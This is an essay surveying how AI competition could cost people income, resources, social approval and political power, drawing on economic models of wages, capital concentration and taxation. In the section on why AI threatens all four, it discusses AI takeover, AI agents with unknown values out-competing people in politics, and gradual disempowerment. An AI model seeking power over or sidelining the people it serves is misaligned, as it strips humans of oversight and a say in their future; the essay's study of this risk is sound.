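# What People Could Lose to AI Competition: Money, Resources, Social Approval and Political Power

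## What it means for AI to outcompete people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at the AI company Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) was willing to assume very powerful AI but doubted that AGI is a well-defined concept. He pictures a continuum with no single point at which AGI arrives. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have written a great deal about what happens to people once machines do most things better and more cheaply, and a common summary of the worry is that AI will outcompete humans.

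The claim that AI outcompetes people is hard to assess without knowing what they are competing for. A bookkeeper whose firm switches to software, a farmer who can't match a data-centre developer's offer for land, a singer whose listeners turn to generated music, and a citizen whose government no longer needs her taxes have all lost to AI, but they have lost different things and would want different remedies.

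### Four prizes

People compete for at least four things worth keeping apart: money, resources, social approval and political power.

Money includes income, what a person receives in a year, and wealth, what a person owns. AI could affect the two very differently, since income can come from work or from capital. Capital means productive assets other than human labour, such as machines, data centres and software, and ownership claims on them. Economists track the split with the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work. If AI does the work more cheaply and wages fall, someone who lives on a salary loses income, while someone who lives on dividends may gain a lot.

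Resources are the limited physical things that money buys: land, energy and raw materials. They need to be considered separately from money because how much land a given sum buys depends on who else is bidding. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that AI will compete with people as consumers as well as workers.

Social approval is the esteem, trust, attention and affection that others give a person. Status means only a person's rank in esteem, so the members of a village can't all have the highest status, even if they are all well liked.

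Political power is the ability to change what a government does. Some of it rests on formal rights, such as the vote. The rest is leverage, which people have when others need something they could withhold, such as work, taxes, obedience or military service. In *Class, Status, Party*, an essay from the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber argued that law can guarantee power but is not normally its source. If he was right, people with votes but no leverage have less secure power than their constitution suggests. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* focuses on leverage and predicts that AI will shift it from people to non-human factors of production, leaving the interests of the powerful less aligned with everyone else's.

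People often have one of the four prizes without another. A pensioner has an income though no employer needs her. A constitutional monarch has enormous status but little power. A rich foreigner can own a lot of property in a city where he has no vote. Weber gave the older example of the American political boss, who gave up social honour and kept his power. He also described segregated minorities, with the Jews of the diaspora as his chief example. Their legal position was precarious, but the surrounding society tolerated them, and often gave them privileges, because it needed them economically. They had leverage with hardly any rights, the opposite of a citizen who can still vote but whom nobody needs.

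### Absolute and relative loss

As an invented example, suppose that national income is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so workers receive 60. AI then multiplies national income by ten while the labour share drops to 10 per cent, so workers receive 100. They are two thirds better off, so they haven't suffered an absolute loss, which means having less than before. But they have suffered a large relative loss, which means having a smaller share of the total. Whether this harms them depends on what they want to buy. They can probably still buy enough food, but they may be less able to buy a flat in the middle of a city than when they had 60, because they must bid against the people who receive the other 900.

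The flat is close to what economists call a positional good, something people value because others lack it. Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the economist Robert Frank (2005) illustrates it with two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the smaller house that is bigger than their neighbours'. The second is between four weeks of holiday while others get six, and two weeks while others get one. Most people choose the longer holiday, even though others get more. So housing is strongly positional and leisure much less so.

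These are hypothetical choices, and people don't always do what they say they would. Frank also cites market evidence from house sizes. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that theories without rank predict. He thinks the rich built bigger houses and changed everyone else's idea of an acceptable house. Easier credit could also explain some of the growth. His critics Kashdan and Klein, in *Assume the Positional* (2006), agree that the scarcity is real but dispute how much waste it causes and whether governments should use taxes to remove it.

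Any loss of a purely positional good is a relative loss. A race has one first place however rich the runners become, and a runner loses it only when someone else gets ahead. Economic growth can't make up for the loss, as the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift point out. Freiman (2014) quotes them on this in *Priority and Position*, then disputes what follows from it.

How widely this applies depends on how many goods are like first place. In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, the philosopher Devon Cass (2023) distinguishes position-defined goods, which consist in holding a certain rank, from position-sensitive goods, whose value only happens to depend on rank. Education is position-sensitive. A degree helps more in the job market when fewer rivals have one, but if highly educated people start new industries, the less educated may still find better jobs. Employers could also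 stop rewarding qualifications that the job doesn't require. Wealth is position-sensitive too. Cass cites Adam Smith's remark that a day labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. In a rich enough society, avoiding that shame might require a cashmere shirt.

A promise of abundance therefore answers some fears about AI reasonably well but doesn't answer others. Growth can replace lost food, medicine and heating, but it can't replace lost rank and does little to make up for a lost say in government. Philosophers often class political influence as positional, meaning that if a few owners of AI have ten times the influence they had before, everyone else has less, whatever happens to living standards.

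### Turning one prize into another

Losing one prize matters less to someone who can use another to get it back. Money can buy resources, unless the seller refuses, the government rations them, or other bidders push the price out of reach. Money can also buy influence through lobbying, campaign donations or owning newspapers, though bribery laws and spending caps limit this, and some sales are forbidden outright. *On complex equality* (Arneson, 2016) gives votes and jury verdicts as examples of things that law or custom should keep off the market.

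Approval can win votes, but popularity helps little where there are no elections or where the winners can't govern. Political power can redistribute money through taxes and benefits, but this may fail if a constitution protects property, owners move their assets abroad, or officials won't enforce the law. Approval is perhaps the hardest of the four to buy. Weber thought that "naked" money power earned nobody honour, but he also observed that property very regularly turns into status in the long run.

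The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice*, based his theory of justice on blocking such conversions. He objected less to inequality within one sphere of life than to domination, by which he meant wealth turning into power and power into deference until one advantage brings all the others. Knoll, in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets this theory as a defence of equal freedom from domination.

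People who have lost their wages to AI, though, would want the block between money and political power to work in only one direction. It would need to be strong enough to stop the owners of the machines from buying the government, while still letting people vote for an income through taxes and benefits, which may be the only way they have left to get one.

### A meaningful role

Even if people get the income back, they might still have nothing to do that anyone wants done. Here, a meaningful role is a position in which others want a person's contribution (participation) or in which the person's choices change collective outcomes (influence). Living comfortably isn't enough to count as a role, but a role doesn't have to be a job. A grandfather whose family relies on him has one, and so does a juror, who has influence for a week even if someone else could have served in her place. People can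 also live happily without such a role, as a contented hermit does.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but his distinctions between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement are also useful here. Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A person could avoid incapacitation, with a good house and good friends, even if humanity were disenfranchised.

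Having power over someone doesn't necessarily take away their role. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit; nobody would say that the coach disempowers them. But his definition of disenfranchisement is about the species, so humanity would still be steering under a single human dictator, even though nearly everyone had lost their say. Influence counts towards a role for ordinary people only if they hold it themselves, alone or together.

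Scenarios of AI competition differ in what people lose, what they keep, whether they can use what they keep to win back what they lost, and what role they still have. The pensioner in the earlier example no longer has an employer who needs her work, but she still has an income and a vote. She can't get her job back by voting, but she and millions of other voters can defend the pension. Her role now comes from her family, her friends and voting, and a bigger pension wouldn't by itself expand that role.

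### Why AI might threaten all four at once

Tractors cost many farmhands their wages, but landowners couldn't use them to write speeches or win arguments in court. Katja Grace's short essay *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (April 2026) offers an account of why AI is different.

The argument starts with cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking of any kind, from getting round a coffee table to managing a corporate takeover. Until recently nearly all of it came from human brains, so the supply grew slowly but was widely spread, because everybody starts with one brain. People sell a good part of their thinking to make a living, and Grace supposes that the chief executive of a large company might indirectly control a million people's worth. But people keep some of their thinking to work out their political interests, learn about the world and negotiate for themselves. AI supplies thinking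 cheaply and without human brains, so a few owners could control most of it. Ordinary people already struggle to see through professional political spin, and they would struggle more if the people producing it had vastly more thinking on their side.

The other half of the account concerns agents, which are systems that act in the world to pursue goals. Companies are racing to build them because an agent is worth more commercially than a tool that a person has to operate. A company can start up AI agents in huge numbers, whereas new people arrive slowly, by birth, and have a lot in common with the people already here. Nobody knows very well what such agents would value, or what they would do if humans couldn't stop them.

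Grace doesn't think any one of these changes would probably cause human extinction. She considers cheap thinking great on its own, and its unequal ownership bad but not fatal. She is alarmed by the combination, in which the new agents end up with most of the new thinking and have values that don't let people flourish.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) expects sufficiently capable AI agents to beat people at all the ways they get what they want, which include earning salaries, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking political action. She finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable and yet still good at political strategy. If she is right, people who lost their wages could not win them back through politics, because their opponents would out-think them there too. She writes that AI agents could prevail all at once or in "a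 trillion small familiar ways". The slow version resembles what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

Both essays rely on argument, without a model or data, and each half of the argument is open to doubt. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. The research group Forethought points out that if AI makes thinking easy to come by, ordinary people could benefit too, because knowledge now held by small expert communities would spread and manipulation would become harder. But it also lists ways AI could worsen people's understanding of the world.

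A more basic objection is that skill isn't the only thing that wins prizes. A pensioner doesn't get her pension by out-thinking anyone. Property titles, votes and family affection also let less capable people hold on to things. Grace allows for this only where those with the might choose to grant people power, as AI that cared about humans would. The objection therefore depends largely on whether entitlements survive once their holders have no other source of power. Weber's view of law supports Grace's position. The long survival of pensions and powerless monarchies counts somewhat against it, but human voters and officials wanted them to last, and AI might change that.

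If AI remains a set of tools, it adds no new competitors, but it still makes thinking cheap. People then compete with each other, and some own far more of this cheap thinking than the rest. Most people would probably notice the effects first in their wages, because they make a living by selling their own thinking.

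## AI does the work more cheaply and wages fall

Economists have an old reason, called comparative advantage, for thinking that people will always find paid work. David Ricardo formalised it in 1817 as a point about trade. Even when one party is better at every task, both gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least. Econlib, an economics website, applied the idea to AI in 2026 with the example of weavers in nineteenth-century Lancashire. A master weaver could wind bobbins faster than his apprentice, but every hour he spent winding took him away from the loom, so the apprentice wound the bobbins. In this argument, AI is the master weaver, and its limited compute, the computing capacity it runs on, corresponds to his limited hours.

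Suppose an hour of computer time produces either 20 business letters or 20 pages of translation, while a human translator can produce one letter or four pages in an hour. The computer is 20 times as fast at letters and five times as fast at translation, but hiring her to translate still increases total output. Translating four pages frees 12 minutes of computer time, enough for four more letters, whereas she could have written only one herself.

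Nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than the price of 12 minutes of computer time, because the machine can translate the same four pages in those 12 minutes. If computer time costs $50 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If the price falls to $5, she can earn at most $1. Her comparative advantage in translation doesn't change, because it depends on how many letters she and the machine each give up per page, not on the price of computer time. She can still get work as a translator, but she can't live on $1 an hour.

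Econlib concedes that cheaper compute lowers what people can earn, but expects physical limits to slow the decline. It estimates that transistors can shrink only about 140-fold more before they reach the width of a carbon atom, and compares this with the 280-fold fall in the cost of running an AI system at the level of GPT-3.5 between 2022 and 2024. But shrinking transistors can't explain most of a 280-fold fall in two years, which rather undermines the point. Software also matters. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, estimate that from 2014 to 2023 better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. They expect both to reach limits eventually. Econlib argues more convincingly that compute may stay scarce because people find more uses for it as it gets cheaper. However,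 the theory of comparative advantage doesn't imply that compute will stay scarce enough for a translator to earn her rent.

### Why a falling labour share isn't a falling wage

The machine in this example does exactly what the translator does. Most machines so far have done part of a job and made the rest of it more valuable. Economists call two inputs gross complements if, as one becomes more abundant, its share of total income falls, and gross substitutes if its share rises. A standard production function shows the difference:

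Y = [0.5 K^r + 0.5 L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and r measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. With one unit of capital and one of labour, output is 1 and each gets half. The table shows what happens when capital grows to 10 and labour stays at 1, assuming that competition leads firms to pay for each unit of an input what an extra unit would add to output.

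| Case | Output | Capital's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, K = 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Complements, r = -1, K = 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 1.65 |
| Substitutes, r = 0.5, K = 10 | 4.3 | 76% | 1.04 |
| Perfect substitutes, r = 1, K = 10 | 5.5 | 91% | 0.50 |

When r is -1, there are too few workers to make full use of the extra machines, and workers collect most of the gain. When r is 0.5, labour's share drops from 50 to 24 per cent, but the wage doubles. Even in the last row, where a machine can replace a worker completely, the wage stays the same. More capital never lowers the wage in this function, however much it lowers labour's share.

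### Wages when land is scarce

Wages fall more easily if people and machines both need something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose output equals land^0.3 times workers^0.7, and robots are perfect substitutes for people. One person working one plot produces 1, of which the worker gets 0.70 and the landowner 0.30. If nine robots join that person on the plot, output rises fivefold, but the wage halves to 0.35 because each worker, human or robot, has a tenth as much land. The landowner's rent rises fivefold to 1.50, and the robots earn 3.16 for their owners, so whether a family gains or loses depends on what it owns.

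*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, bases its forecast on this mechanism. For the next couple of decades, Barnett is less worried about a shortage of land than about a shortage of factories, roads and railways. Doubling the American rail network would be a huge job, while the world's stock of computing power doubles every few years. If AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they need, each extra worker adds little output, and wages drop.

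Better technology pushes wages up. In the land example, an invention that doubled what the same land and workers could produce would bring the wage back to 0.70. AI could also help build factories and do research, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives. He doesn't think this can last, because productivity can't keep growing forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, he expects conditions to return to those before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew until scarce farmland had pushed wages down to subsistence.

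In those centuries, the cost of survival put a floor under wages. If wages fell below it, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. For AI systems, the floor is the cost of the energy they run on, which could be far below the cost of keeping a human alive.

Barnett guesses, without using a model, that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The arithmetic about atoms does show that wages can't grow forever, but it is weak evidence about the next hundred years, since 1 per cent growth for a century less than triples productivity. The 2 in 3 figure depends on AI using up most useful inventions quickly, or on machines multiplying too fast for inventions to compensate. Barnett also stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People could live well on dividends, government benefits or charity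 while earning almost nothing, although in his scenario computers could also compete for farmland and make food more expensive.

### Three models of the transition

Barnett argues mostly from the end state, whereas Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, try to follow wages on the way there. They split work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's facial expression, and rank them by how much computation a machine would need. Machines can do every task up to a threshold that rises over time. People and machines are perfect substitutes in those tasks, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are gross complements, so output needs all of them.

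Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output by using plentiful capital for more tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. The gain in output outweighs the crowding at first, but not later. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend heavily on each other, wages climb with no sign of trouble until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do everything.

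Saving can delay the fall in wages because it funds new machines, which still require people for the tasks machines can't yet do. The simulations differ in how quickly those tasks run out.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks a year, never all | Rise with output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
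| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Korinek and Suh chose their parameters for illustration, so the thresholds that follow aren't measurements. Faster automation raises wage growth as long as machines take over less than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse to about a third of their starting level. The 5 and 20 years in the AGI scenarios come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

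Even in the most optimistic scenario, business as usual, wages peak after about 10 years if the model includes a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives only a tenth of income. By year 25 labour is no longer scarce at all, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. A society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sounds more reassuring. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all valuable work using compute, and that compute keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, which is probably true of producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality or design, is supplementary, and growth can continue even if the amount of it stays fixed. In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside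 people, but people alone may do some of the supplementary work.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the comparative-advantage argument, and the translator example does fit it. Restrepo finds that wages settle at or below the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Because that cap stays fixed while compute and output keep growing, labour's share of income goes to zero.

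Fortune's (2026) report on the paper emphasised that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo is more tentative, writing that much of today's work "may never be automated". Neither claim offers workers much comfort. In his model, supplementary jobs stay unautomated because so many people are available to do them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

But Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He imagines sending a few workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would gain by moving them, but an efficient economy has no such gains left to make. So wages outside the zone must be at least as high as wages inside it.

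The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure the change in wages from different baselines. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage when machines can do everything equals the wage when they can do nothing, and the collapse is a fall from the peak in between. Workers today are between these extremes, with computers and machines that already make their labour more valuable. Thompson and colleagues make this objection in their reply to Restrepo, and doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

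Land is also a problem for the proof, because workers in the AI-free zone would have to bid for it against everyone outside. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise. It does in the land example, where human wages and rent together rise from 1.00 to about 1.85 when the robots arrive. But the landowner gets all of the gain, and a tenant with no land is left with half of what she had.

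Society as a whole gets richer in both papers, but it may not in *Robots Are Us*, which Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues first circulated in 2015. People in its model live for two periods. They work and save when young, then spend everything when old and leave nothing to their children. Young people can write code or do a job that needs no machines (the paper's example is being a priest). Code and physical capital together produce the economy's goods.

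Suppose code becomes more durable. At first coders are in demand, their wages rise, and the young save more, which pays for more capital. But as code accumulates, later coders have to compete with everything earlier coders wrote. *Robots Are Us* gives the example of Junior, the 2013 world computer chess champion, whose old code largely put new chess programmers out of business. As wages fall, the young save less, while the old spend their capital before they die. If capital shrinks enough, output ends up lower than it would have been without the more durable code, and later generations are poorer.

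Whether capital shrinks when wages fall depends on who saves. Korinek and Suh assume a single household that lives forever and owns all the capital, so it keeps investing from its other income when wages collapse. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, finds that unrealistic and points to the debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind. The opposite assumption, that nobody leaves anything to their children, is also extreme. Large inheritances, or a public fund that kept investing, could stop capital from shrinking. The paper that assumes this finds that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, though blunt measures such as weakening intellectual property rights may backfire.

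### Young workers in exposed jobs

We can learn little from these models about the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells AI. In its modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper also reports a survey of American adults, whose median answers imply that by 2030 national output will be 8 per cent higher and cognitive employment 4 per cent lower.

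The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they aren't describing a general collapse in work.

AI is an obvious possible cause, since it is good at the textbook tasks that firms give to beginners. But many of the jobs exposed to AI are in software and other office industries, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Firms that need to save money also tend to stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so young workers suffer first in most slowdowns. To address this, the 2025 version of the Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared more and less exposed jobs within the same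 firm and still found the gap. This makes a bad year at particular companies a less likely explanation, but a firm short of cash might still cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

That earlier version found that the number of jobs changed more than pay did, whereas the models in this section mostly predict changes in pay. Both can be right if employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. The Washington Post reported that the number of American computer programmers is at a 45-year low, which Kotlikoff sees as the decline he predicted. But American statistics count programmers separately from software developers, so some of the missing programmers may just have a different job title.

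Evidence on the whole economy is thinner. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, by Fornaro and Wolf, cites early studies from 2026 which find that AI makes firms more productive, leads them to replace workers with capital and lowers the labour share. Wages can rise while the labour share falls, as in the case of r = 0.5 above, so these findings don't show whether workers are worse off.

The employment figures fit Restrepo's account of a transition in which automation is limited by AI capabilities rather than compute. Workers suddenly lose income when machines become able to do their tasks, while workers whose tasks machines can't do yet become more valuable. But an ordinary downturn in technology hiring could produce much the same figures. Healthy average wages don't refute Korinek and Suh either, because their model predicts them until quite late. Falling pay for experienced workers across many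 jobs exposed to AI would be stronger evidence, if it happened when investment was high and interest rates were not the problem.

If AI is causing the gap, it could do lasting damage even if it never becomes able to do senior jobs. Accountants, for example, gain experience by working in junior jobs. A firm that automates those jobs saves money now, but the young people it doesn't hire may not be trained elsewhere.

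The speed of this change is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people for these tasks would stay cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Living without a wage

Suppose the translator can now earn only $1 an hour, but has another income that covers her rent and food. She has lost her salary and the bargaining power that went with it, since clients could replace striking translators with cheap computer time. She can still vote, and in the land example that could be enough to win back the lost income. Output there is five times as large, so a transfer of about 7 per cent of it would restore what human workers lost. In *Robots Are Us* there may be no such surplus in the long run, and help would have to reach the young during the boom.

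With other money, she no longer has to live on $1 an hour, so she can accept that wage or translate poems for nothing. As long as somebody wants the translations, she has a small role, in the sense of participation. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that after AGI "we would not be missed", meaning by the economy. Her children would still miss her, and so might a choir or a neighbour she looks after, though none of that depends on her being a translator.

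Her security depends on where the money comes from. Voters and officials can end a state benefit. Dividends would continue for as long as she owned the shares, but most people who live on a salary don't own nearly enough shares to live on.

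## A few people own the automated economy

A small part of the population owns most shares, so dividends could grow enormously without most households getting much of them. In December 2025, Epoch AI economist Philip Trammell and podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described where this could lead in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. In their scenario, humans still own everything and humanity as a whole gets far richer, but nearly all the wealth ends up with the people who were richest when machines took over the work, or with their heirs.

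The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. He expected inequality to keep growing from one generation to the next unless governments redistributed heavily, or wars or spendthrift heirs broke up the fortunes.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital and labour were gross complements, they argue, so when the rich saved and bought more machines, the return on capital fell and other people's wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, although it recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming.

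Full automation would end this correction. If robots can build and run other robots, someone who owns a thousand of them can buy another thousand without running short of workers. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and can make everything people value, or something close enough. People could still have jobs, and wages might even be high, but wages would be a tiny part of all income. A family's place in the economy would then depend on what it owned at the start, how much it saved and what return it earned.

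### What people own at the start

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If wages became negligible and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest national income Gini they know of is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

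But rich and poor people own different things. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, the next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. These figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount. Ownership is also unequal within the groups, so the true coefficient is higher.

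The poorer half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to do badly. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most buyers are paying for the building and for being near other people, and a robot factory needs neither. This forecast may be too hasty, because people without jobs would still want to live near their friends, and a flat in a popular city is partly a positional good, so its price could rise with the incomes of the rich. Trammell and Patel's example, a family house in Kansas City, probably wouldn't benefit much.

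### Two families with the same return

Suppose two families each have $1 million that earns 10 per cent a year, and neither has a wage. One saves 80 per cent of its income and the other saves 30 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 3 per cent a year respectively.

| Years | Saving family | Spending family | Spending family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
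| 25 | $6.8 million | $2.1 million | 23% |
| 50 | $47 million | $4.4 million | 9% |
| 100 | $2,200 million | $19 million | 1% |

At first the spending family lives much better, on $70,000 a year compared with the saving family's $20,000. After 27 years, the saving family also spends more. The spending family's loss is only relative, but it can no longer outbid the other family for a beach house or for influence over a politician.

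In the old economy, the saving family's machines would have raised the spending family's wages, but nobody earns wages now. Fortunes would grow further apart even if each generation picked up its saving habits at random, because some families would happen to have several savers in a row, and the descendants of a spendthrift couldn't rebuild the family's wealth by working.

Investors are also unlikely to earn equal returns. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the best returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Much of each year's growth comes from young private firms, which only founders, early employees and large investors can own directly. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing value of secret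 technology, which small investors can't assess and firms don't want to publish. The rise puts more capital out of ordinary savers' reach, but it doesn't show that this capital earns more.

Trammell has since sounded less worried. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he stressed to Patel that much of the market remains public and said that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. AI could also make it cheaper for companies to meet the disclosure rules that discourage them from going public. He guesses that investing in the whole economy will get easier. That would narrow the gap in returns, but it wouldn't help people with nothing to invest, or stop the saving family from pulling ahead.

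### Poor countries and poor children

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Their many workers produced little because they lacked equipment and know-how, and importing these made them much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a large workforce will no longer attract investment. In that case, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. Some countries can offer energy or minerals instead, as the Gulf states do when American firms build data centres there. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

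Trammell advises these countries to buy into the world's stock markets now, through a state fund or by helping citizens buy shares. He told Patel returns would be so high that even small savings could pay for a lot of consumption later. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, raised a more hopeful possibility in the same conversation. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best ones, firms in Nigeria could use them to skip a stage of development, as Nigerians did with mobile banking. The firms would still need capital in the form of computers to run the models.

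Children face a similar problem. People now save out of their wages, and their savings pay for equipment that raises the next generation's wages. Without wages, a child's prospects would depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. Talent and education, which now help some poor children overtake rich ones, would count for little. If parents also lived much longer, their children might be poor for most of their lives because they would inherit so late.

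Family fortunes often didn't last because heirs squandered them. Trammell and Patel expect more families to set up trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Imas is less worried, because rich people have usually wanted admiration and spent their money to get it, for example by building libraries. Patel thinks a few exceptions are enough to concentrate wealth, because someone who only wants to accumulate it will eventually own more than all the people who build libraries.

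### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. They would tax big inheritances more heavily still and perhaps give every baby some capital. About half of what people leave behind is money they simply hadn't spent when they died, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living does. They also think redistribution should become easier to justify, because governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work, and that reason doesn't apply to work done by machines.

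They accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because growth would depend directly on saving. They worry more that capital will leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She can put all her new investment in the other country without moving any machines. At a 5 per cent return, she will have twice as much there in about a decade, and at a 100 per cent return, within a year. Robot factories also don't need skilled workers nearby, so she could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

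The tax therefore works only if nearly every country takes part, but any country that stays out can attract the others' capital. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that didn't report their American customers. A large economy can impose sanctions like this at little cost to itself and do serious damage to a small tax haven. But a haven full of robot factories might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments to monitor one another and keep their promises, though they call this hope tenuous. Governments could tax land, which can't be moved abroad, but a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than they earn.

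### What Albrecht disputes

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, that would require capital to grow without limit, and people add to capital only while the return is high enough. He supposes that savers want 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting, and that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year as better models come out. Capital would then have to keep earning about 33 per cent a year before depreciation, however much of it there was. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

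The 33 per cent figure depends on rapid progress. If progress slowed, machines would stay useful for longer and savers could accept a lower return. Limits on energy or land, which Albrecht also mentions, would be harder to overcome. But inequality could become extreme well before capital's share reached 100 per cent. If capital received 70 per cent of income, with a Gini of 0.9, and everyone got an equal wage from the other 30 per cent, the Gini for all income would be 0.63, the same as the South African record. Actual wages would be less equal than this example assumes. Still, people who own nothing would have a wage, so they would be much better off than under full automation without redistribution.

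Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, and governments take half of all returns. Firms must then earn 10 per cent on a machine before anyone will finance it, so they don't build the ones that would have earned 7. Workers have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide agreement could stop owners from moving their capital to another country, but they could still save less.

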